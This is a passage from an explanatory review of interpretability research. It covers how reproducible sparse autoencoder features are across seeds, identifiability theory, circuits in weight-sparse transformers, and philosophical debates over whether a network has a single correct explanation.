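More training data helps, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compares SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched those from the larger run rose from 2 to 17 to 29 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to the larger run's at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have stopped changing.

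Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such runs will converge on the same features as the data grow, but their proof assumes that all the best solutions share the same features. More data can't guarantee this, because it can bring training closer to a best solution but can't make that solution unique.

### Which features come back?

The averages include both features that reappear in almost every training run and features that reappear in almost none. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

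Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. The unstable features also tended to concern surface details of the text, such as fragments of words.

As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the activation space in each run, and only the choice of atoms within it varied. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the 20 were recovered only about a quarter of the time. This is the three-atom problem on a larger scale, since the data determine the plane but not the atoms in it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some unstable features in a real model may have other causes,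 but where one does arise this way, the plane is the part of the explanation worth reporting.

Sometimes the most important features are the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines five models whose activations vary far more along some directions than others. SAEs trained with different random seeds shared about half of all their features but only 5 to 11 per cent of their 50 most important. The cause was the direction of greatest variation, which each SAE represented with a different set of atoms. After that direction was removed from the data, the SAEs shared 73 to 99.5 per cent of their top 50. Gerasimov and colleagues may have missed such an effect because they removed features in random groups, where a few very important ones would have little effect on the result.

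Stability also depends on k, which the researcher chooses. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable with k = 64 and 56 per cent with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, replacing TopK with the absolute-value penalty nearly eliminated unstable features but made reconstruction worse.

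### The same dictionary, different codes

Most of these comparisons concern atoms, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs could learn identical dictionaries and still explain the same activation differently. With the three atoms in the plane, for example, one encoder could describe (2, 1) with a and b, and another with a and c. They prove the general version by building a dictionary with two extra atoms in a plane that two others already span. For any encoder that uses this dictionary, there is another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

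The restricted isometry property would prevent this, but checking it would mean examining every possible combination of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate restricted isometry property, which covers only combinations that actually arise. They take the codes of two inputs, let S be the set of atoms active in either, and require the original property only for codes that use atoms in S alone.

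They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct the data well, their atoms and codes nearly match, apart from order and sign. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, but that error is well above zero on real activations, so the guarantee is looser. The proof also assumes that atoms occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. When Nelson and colleagues later formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, they found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak and replaced it.

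They changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways. One change allows negative strengths, so that the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. Another adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry condition:

(1/|S|) · Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j in S

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are atoms, and their product is zero when they are perpendicular. The three atoms in the plane would get a penalty of 2/3. The last change replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps, since a single step may not find the best code.

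The table shows the results of adding these changes one after another. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both SAEs for the same input, divided by the number active in either. DINOv2 is a vision model.

| SAE | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
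| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia-160M, most of the improvement comes from allowing negative strengths, and the isometry penalty reverses some of it. The penalty did improve the dictionary in one respect. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a standard search algorithm, the overlap was 0.472 with the penalty and 0.398 without it. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap, which they attribute to difficulties in training.

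For Pythia-160M, all three variants reduced the typical difference between two SAEs' codes from about half the size of the codes, under TopK, to between a fifth and a third.

Negative strengths helped, which is a little surprising because in the three-atom example they add a third code for the same point. Allowing them narrows the choice of dictionary but widens the choice of codes for a given dictionary, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

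### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They start by assuming that true features exist and ask what SAEs should then find. Suppose a model builds every representation from M atoms, using at most K of them at a time with non-negative strengths, and suppose the atoms satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry condition. If every combination of K atoms occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths, then:

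- no other dictionary with the same M and K reproduces all the representations exactly;
- no dictionary can do so with fewer than K atoms per input;
- any dictionary with fewer than M atoms in total must use at least 2K of them for some input.

The competing dictionaries must satisfy the isometry condition too. Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with words for everyday objects. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so the new word would save nothing.

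The theorem assumes an exact fit and the right number of atoms, and real SAEs have neither. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

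where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The result assumes the right K and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, and it requires that no atom always accompanies another. As SAEs grow, they should recover more and more atoms, starting with the most common.

If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem guarantees recovery of only the √(m/C) most common atoms. With C = 1, that is 64 atoms for an SAE of size m = 4,096. In simulations, the SAEs recovered far more than that.

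Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73 per cent of atoms for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a close match in every larger SAE.

They also trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that between 26 and 59 per cent of atoms matched. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, typically gave a match of only 1 per cent and never more than 15 per cent. This comparison matters because similar collections might have produced similar directions under any method.

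Another prediction concerns feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by narrower ones in a larger SAE. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that SAE features are arbitrary. Suppose a model has one atom for "pet" and further atoms for "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one atom available for these concepts will learn a general pet feature. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature responds to pets in general. With three, it can represent each concept separately, and the general feature should return.

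Peng and colleagues found this pattern with the beginnings of words. In the smallest SAE, one feature responded to nearly everything beginning with "a". At 2,048 atoms, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own features, and the general feature responded to only 24 to 39 per cent of those cases. At 131,072 atoms, the SAE had both specific features and a general one that again responded to at least 93 per cent of those cases. The drop in the general feature's coverage disappeared when smaller SAEs could use as many atoms per input as the largest ones, so too small a k may be the main cause of splitting.

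### Do the findings conflict?

Peng and colleagues' finding that 70 per cent of features persist is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30 per cent are shared, because the two figures measure different things. The 70 per cent figure comes from small SAEs. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2 per cent of an SAE with 131,072 atoms. Those 2,900 could persist while most of the larger dictionary changed with every seed. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test, requiring both a feature's encoder and its decoder to match, whereas Peng and colleagues compared only the atoms.

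Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in larger SAEs, but a lower percentage can still mean more repeatable features. Their 42 per cent on Pythia-160M is about 13,800 features, while their 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B is about 39,300. The two language models also differ, so SAE size may not be the only reason for the gap. If rare features are the last to become repeatable, the recovery principle implies that the number of repeatable features should grow as SAEs get larger, even as the percentage falls. In GPT-2, the unstable features were indeed the rarer ones.

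The type of model may also matter. Paulo and Belrose studied activations inside models that predict text, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Peng and colleagues studied finished embeddings of whole texts, and they describe tests on internal activations as a natural next step.

Researchers disagree about whether larger SAEs would learn the unstable features consistently. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs with a suitable k to recover more atoms, whereas Paulo and Belrose think SAEs diverge as they grow. If some features share a plane, as in the artificial data, the isometry condition fails for them, and a larger SAE may never learn the same atoms from every seed. Longer training doesn't seem to be enough, since about 8 per cent of features in GPT-2 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Training wider SAEs on such activations with several seeds would show whether features that share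 a plane eventually separate.

Peng and colleagues' theory leaves some freedom of its own when features form a hierarchy. If "dog" is active only when "pet" is, then for any λ

z₁·pet + z₂·dog = (z₁ + λ·z₂)·pet + z₂·(dog − λ·pet)

where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths. When λ is positive, the two descriptions have the same features active on the same inputs, but the direction for "dog" differs. The data can therefore determine when a feature is active without determining its direction. This is harmless for someone who wants to know which texts mention dogs. It matters to someone who plans to change the model's behaviour by adding the "dog" direction to its activations.

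### Repeatable features and true ones

Agreement between runs does not prove that a feature is real, because the absolute-value penalty would break the tie at (2, 1) the same way in every run.

Runs can also agree because they share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, with the same seed. An earlier study had reported that features in this collection matched across a model's layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depended on the shared seed.

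Conversely, two SAEs could each find a different half of the true features. Every feature would be correct, and none would be repeatable.

To check directly whether a method recovers the true features, researchers need data whose features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another popular design, BatchTopK, recovered only three, although it accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data. TopK's success suggests that the data did determine the features and that BatchTopK failed because of its method.

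When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Almost all the features they recovered were the most common ones, as expected from the recovery principle.

On real models, researchers often judge a feature by whether a language model can describe it and use the description to predict where it is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and that a random network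 may largely preserve this structure. But in later layers, features from trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few.

Training SAEs with different seeds can reveal a difference between trained and random networks that description scores don't show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score well.

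A network may not use a feature even if the feature is repeatable and reflects real structure in the activations. The SAE's training objective depends on the activations of one layer, not on what later layers do with them. Interventions can test whether the network uses a feature, but they also need a comparison. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of whether editing a feature changes the intended fact without changing others, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A researcher who says that a network uses a particular feature should therefore show that the feature recurs across seeds and that editing it works better than editing the nearest equivalent in a partly random SAE.

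## Can networks be trained so that fewer explanations fit?

The regularisers discussed so far are part of the explanation method and leave the network unchanged. LIME limits the number of patches, and an SAE limits the number of active atoms. Srinivas argues for regularising the network instead. Training usually scores only a network's outputs, and the same outputs can come from many different gradients and internal features. An explanation built on gradients or features therefore depends partly on chance details of training, unless training also constrains those gradients or features.

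### The same function with different features

Suppose one layer produces a list of activations h, and the next layer multiplies it by a table of weights W. For any invertible matrix M,

(W·M⁻¹)·(M·h) = W·h

A network that stores M·h instead of h therefore computes the same function, provided its next layer uses W·M⁻¹. For example, suppose h₁ responds to cats, h₂ responds to dogs, and the next layer computes 3·h₁ + h₂. Another network could store h₁ + h₂ and h₂, and compute

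3·(h₁ + h₂) − 2·h₂

The result is the same, but the first unit now responds to both animals. The second unit still responds only to dogs and has a negative weight, even though dogs raise the output.

Real architectures allow only some of these changes. If a ReLU follows the units, mixing them before the ReLU must give the same result as mixing them after it. Suppose the units have values 2 and −1, and the mixing adds the second value to the first. Applying the ReLU and then mixing gives (2, 0), but mixing first gives (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). The only invertible matrices that give the same result in either order for all inputs are those that reorder the units or multiply them by positive numbers. This gives individual neurons a special status, which researchers call a privileged basis. Srinivas considers it a weak foundation for interpretability because it arises by accident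 and training does nothing to guarantee it.

A transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity, but it does have normalisation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the activations by their root mean square. Stretching one channel would change that number, but a rotation leaves it alone. Anyone can therefore rotate the whole residual stream of such a model and undo the rotation wherever a later layer reads it, without changing a single output. (RMSNorm's own weights have to be folded into the next layer first.)

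### Penalising steep gradients

Consider again the data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the correct output is 2·x₁. When an explanation method applied a squared penalty, it reported weights of (1, 1) for a model that really computed 2·x₁. Now suppose the penalty is part of a linear model's training, which minimises

prediction error + λ·||∇f(x)||²

The trained model is then close to x₁ + x₂, so an explanation that gives the features equal weight is correct.

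Too large a penalty makes the weights too small. If the error is squared and the inputs have a mean square of 1, each weight ends up at 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.1 that is about 0.95, but with λ = 2 it is 0.5, so the model outputs half of what it should.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using a gradient penalty and other methods that make a network less sensitive to small changes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but most changes to those numbers produce something unlike a photograph. They used an autoencoder to estimate 128 directions in which each image could change and still look natural.

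Moderate regularisation made the networks less sensitive to unnatural changes but barely affected their sensitivity to natural ones. Stronger regularisation reduced both sensitivities, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients also looked more like images. Their similarity to a gradient from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, was highest at a moderate level of regularisation.

So training can give gradients structure that they otherwise lack. Srinivas and colleagues did not show that it makes them unique, because they compared each network's gradients with the diffusion model's and not with those of other trained networks. Two gradients can be equally similar to a reference and still differ from each other. The study also used gradients of logits, which can change without affecting any prediction if the same function of the input is added to every logit.

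### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, regularised the internal computation of language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Rotating the residual stream of such a model would usually make many of the zero weights nonzero, so this constraint removes most of the freedom to rotate.

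They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, with every other component frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the constraint) that predicted code equally well.

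The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the circuit than the circuit's size, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task and could easily have failed.

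In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described scale and cost as obstacles.

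Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. Because the test keeps the best of many rules, it shows that a good description exists, but other descriptions might pass too.

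Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the activations sparse instead. Their small model, trained on children's stories, uses at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer at a time. Descriptions of its neurons predicted where they would be active with 87 per cent accuracy, against 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. The layer's output is already a sum of a few known directions, so nobody has to infer them. An SAE trained on one layer's output recovered these directions poorly, even when given the correct number of atoms and the correct k, with an average similarity of 0.47 between a true direction and the nearest atom.

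Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefits. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on ordinary language models before and after pruning. After 60 per cent of a Gemma 3 model's weights were removed, the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent.

### Do the smaller circuits have rivals?

Sparsity can leave a tie between two sets of features. Suppose later layers read four quantities from two channels: h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. This takes six nonzero weights. If the network instead stores the rotated features (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2, reading the same four quantities also takes six.

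A sparse network can also contain redundant pathways. In the bracket-counting model, Gao and colleagues found that one attention layer largely repeated the work of the layer before it. Scarce weights might be expected to limit such repetition, much as learning several tasks reduced the number of explanations for toy networks. The researchers removed the repetition and rescaled the earlier layer's output to compensate. The resulting circuit is easier to read, but it omits a redundancy present in the network.

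The most direct test of uniqueness is Drori's (2026) replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits that complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names had opposite genders in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's.

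Sentences with two male or two female names distinguish between these rules. The full model was right on 81 per cent of them, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names had the same gender. These circuits and those that follow the first name are rival explanations, because they make opposite predictions on new inputs.

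The search even found circuits for continuing the sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a task the model had no reason to have learned. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for a real pronoun task. Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training. The experiments also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori suspects gives larger but more faithful circuits.

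*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examined whether sparsity makes a model use the same circuit for every phrasing of a task. In the models OpenAI released, different phrasings still used different circuits. These circuits overlapped more as the models became sparser, but on the quotation-mark task, their overlap with circuits for an unrelated task grew by a comparable amount. Sparser models may therefore just reuse the same few components for everything.

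It is less clear whether two sparse networks trained from different seeds learn the same circuits. Korznikov and colleagues used one seed for all 35 models, so their results cannot settle this. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks from three seeds at each of several sparsity levels on a task about the next step in a proof. But their comparison of attention heads across seeds breaks ties in a fixed order, which can create agreement. When they compared a dense network with one in which 75 per cent of weights were zero, the ten highest-scoring heads overlapped by 0.67 with fixed tie-breaking and by 0.03 with random tie-breaking.

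### Models that people can read

A more radical option is to avoid networks that need explaining. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) describe interpretable models as ones whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. A short list of if-then rules is an example. They prefer such models where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a language model this way.

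Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. An explanation that matched a complicated model on every input could replace the model, so if the model is still needed, the explanation must be wrong on some inputs. Rudin argues that it is safer to make high-stakes decisions with a model that serves as its own explanation. She also disputes the assumption that such models must be less accurate, especially for tables of data with meaningful features.

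Part of the argument relies on the Rashomon effect, where many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If many models fit well, there is a good chance at least one is simple.

The same effect limits what we can learn about the world from a simple model. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models 2·x₁, 2·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are all easy to read and fit perfectly. A bank that deploys 2·x₁ can correctly tell applicants that x₂ had no effect on their scores, but it cannot conclude that x₂ is irrelevant to the outcome, because the other two models fit the data equally well.

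Regularised training does not remove this limit. The gradient penalty selects x₁ + x₂ regardless of which feature really matters, so the scientist still needs data in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

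## Must there be one right explanation?

Even in a network designed to be easy to interpret, several circuits can fit the same evidence. Some researchers think that at most one of those circuits can be right and that the evidence is still too weak to show which. Others think there is no single right explanation.

### The case for a true mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that researchers often write as if a network had one correct breakdown into parts. It cites one review that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features", and another that refers to "carving neural networks at their joints".

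Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a realist view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that to do this, a network must have learned regularities in that data and must use them in its internal computation. They call the idealised account of that computation the network's ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique.

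They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's, layer by layer. For example, a program can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, or by sorting each half and merging the halves. Both programs match the outputs of a network that sorts, but at most one takes the same steps as the network.

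Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Success is weaker evidence of truth when conflicting explanations all succeed, as thousands did for the tiny XOR network. A realist can reply that Putnam's argument is about success at making new predictions, whereas those explanations only had to fit the network's behaviour on the four possible inputs.

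Although they are realists, they accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's performance needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer the model roughly.

They also leave open whether people could understand an ur-explanation. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, but they offer it as a conjecture, without arguing for it. If it is false, a network could have a true mechanism but no explanation that a person could follow.

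### Explanations as tools

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict, control or decide. Méloux and colleagues point out that, on this view, it may not matter if several explanations work.

One source of this view is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that a scientific theory needs only to get observable results right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies it to sparse autoencoders. Researchers can use an autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts. The comparison with physics is imperfect, because nobody can see an electron but researchers can record every activation in a network. They still can't directly observe which way of grouping the activations matters.

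According to Schuster and Boge, pragmatists hold that no explanation is ideal in every context. For example, one can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the weather and the laws of optics, or by tracing sunlight into and out of the raindrops.

Pragmatists still have to choose between rival explanations when those explanations make different predictions, as Drori's pronoun circuits did. Even someone who only wants to predict the model's behavior needs to know which circuit to trust on new kinds of sentences.

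### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to the mean and the median. A statistic usually reduces a dataset to a few numbers, and they define an explanation as something that does the same to a function:

F(f, D, x) = a list of k numbers

Here f is the function, D is a distribution of inputs, and x is one input. Gradients, SHAP and LIME all have this form, as do error rates and measures of fairness.

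If five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £390,000, their mean income is £100,000 and their median income is £30,000. Bordt and colleagues think it would be absurd to benchmark the mean and median to find out which is the better summary, because statisticians already know what each shows and misses.

They say that a statistic has an interpretation only if it clearly captures some intuitive idea, and that attributions don't meet this standard. One way to show that an idea has been captured is to show that different definitions of it agree. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of computability, and all of them turned out to be equivalent. Attribution methods are all meant to capture which features are important, but they give different results, so they can't all be capturing the same idea. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the closest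 input that would get a different decision, does have a clear interpretation, since it shows the user what would need to change.

This approach works less well for mechanisms. The two toy networks from earlier, one with an OR at the output and one with an AND, both copy their input to their output, so every statistic of that function is the same for both. Yet fixing one node at 0 disables only the one with the AND. Bordt and colleagues extend their view to probes and SAEs by treating them as statistics of activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* objects that a claim such as "this component implements this step" is about what happens under intervention, so testing it also requires a causal model.

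### One answer for each question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries to reconcile these views. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once someone has fixed the explanation task, the network determines which explanation does best. Similarly, a city has no single best map, but anyone who specifies the journeys and the paper size can measure which map leads to the fewest wrong turns.

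Two maps could still tie, so an objective answer need not be unique. The paper replies that realists need identifiability too, since a researcher who claims to have found the true algorithm must have evidence that singles it out.

Realism can be restated in these terms as the prediction that, as researchers add more queries about a network's internals at the same level of detail, the explanations that survive should eventually differ only in trivial ways.

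### When do two explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues say that two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but describe different mechanisms. The mechanisms can differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out.

Many pairs of explanations don't conflict in this sense. We can say that a calculator adds numbers, that it adds digits and carries, or that its transistors switch on and off. All three are right, because they describe different levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues on similar grounds that no single level is the real mechanism. Explanations of different behaviours don't conflict either, nor do explanations that differ only in their labels, such as two XOR formulas that swap 1 and 0.

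Accepting several levels doesn't help when one method returns two circuits for one behaviour, both described at the same level.

### Two notations or two theories?

Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations. Consider a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, where x is the weight's distance from its resting position and v is its velocity. The Lagrangian formulation uses kinetic energy minus potential energy:

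L = ½mv² − ½kx²

It considers whole paths through time. The weight takes a path on which very slight changes make essentially no difference to the total of L. The Hamiltonian formulation uses momentum, p, and adds the energies:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

It describes how the weight's state changes from moment to moment. The position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p = p/m, and the momentum at the rate −∂H/∂x = −kx. Both formulations lead to the same equation of motion:

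mass × acceleration = −kx

Méloux and colleagues say the two formulations differ on what exists but make the same predictions. They call this contrastive underdetermination, the philosophers' term for evidence that does not favour one theory over its rivals.

The term can apply when the evidence collected so far doesn't separate the rivals, or when no possible evidence could. Mechanics gives an example of the second case, since a weight's motion can be described by its velocity or its momentum, and the equation p = mv translates one description into the other. If the mass is 2, a velocity of 3 is a momentum of 6, and a tap that adds 1 to the velocity adds 2 to the momentum. Every experiment on the weight can be described either way, so it's reasonable to regard the two formulations as two notations for one theory.

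Rival circuits usually fail this test. In the toy network with two redundant nodes, A and B, forcing A to 1 changes the output of the circuit with only A but not the output of the circuit with only B. No translation can remove that difference, so the circuits are different theories. An experiment can show that both are incomplete.

The XOR neuron that could be read as either NAND or NOR is a less obvious case. An experiment can set the neuron to the values it takes when zero, one or two inputs are on, and compare the effects on later neurons. If the neuron computes NAND, the values for zero and one inputs should have the same effect. If it computes NOR, the values for one and two inputs should have the same effect. Unless all three values have the same effect, this experiment can rule out at least one reading.

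Unrestricted correspondence maps come closer to permanent underdetermination. In the AND network, the wrong algorithm passed every interchange intervention under a suitable map. The two formulations of mechanics agree on what it means to tap the weight, but in the network the map itself determines which change to the activations counts as changing the algorithm's variable. A researcher can therefore redraw the map to avoid an unfavorable result, and more interventions of the same kind won't help decide between algorithms.

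Some ties may also persist because the experiment that would settle them is too hard to find. Méloux and colleagues note that many questions about a network's mechanisms are computationally hard, which may fundamentally limit what researchers can determine.

### A dispute about rearrangements

Researchers have proposed rival mechanisms for networks that learn to combine rearrangements. In one version of the task, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other.

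*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concludes that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued instead that neurons sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. When the right answer is outside a class, a neuron raises the scores of the answers outside it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts had missed some structure. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and the neurons' weights reflect those vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit this description exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier studies noticed. The earlier observations were therefore compatible, although neither study had worked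 out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

The new account also explained why networks learn one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size. The more common kind needs at least 25 neurons, and the rarer kind needs 100.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to guarantee a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks tested, and took about a third as long as checking every input. The program based on classes could not guarantee a minimum accuracy for any of the networks.

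Failing to get a guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the choices made in turning an informal account into a proof may have been too cautious. Interventions, by contrast, can support an explanation that is wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a model where the class account could not be right, and the results still favoured that account.

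This case should encourage realists, since a better description removed much of the conflict. But Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks they examined.

### Can simplicity break a tie?

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success on data that was not available when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

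log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

Nobody should be able to adjust a good explanation just to fit awkward data. This is a good reason to distrust an unrestricted correspondence map, which researchers can adjust to fit almost any algorithm. But the definition compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations can both qualify.

Simplicity is also hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss counting the entities in an explanation, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with 40 of its 4,096 atoms, and another describes it equally well with 39 of its 131,072. The second description uses fewer atoms but takes more bits. Naming an atom takes 12 bits in the first SAE and 17 in the second, so if each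 atom's strength takes another 8 bits, the first description is 800 bits long and the second 975. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length for SAEs avoided unwanted feature splitting, but they regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

Explanations that are mirror images of each other pose a different problem. In the toy network, a preference that treats nodes A and B alike gives no reason to choose the circuit with only A over the circuit with only B.

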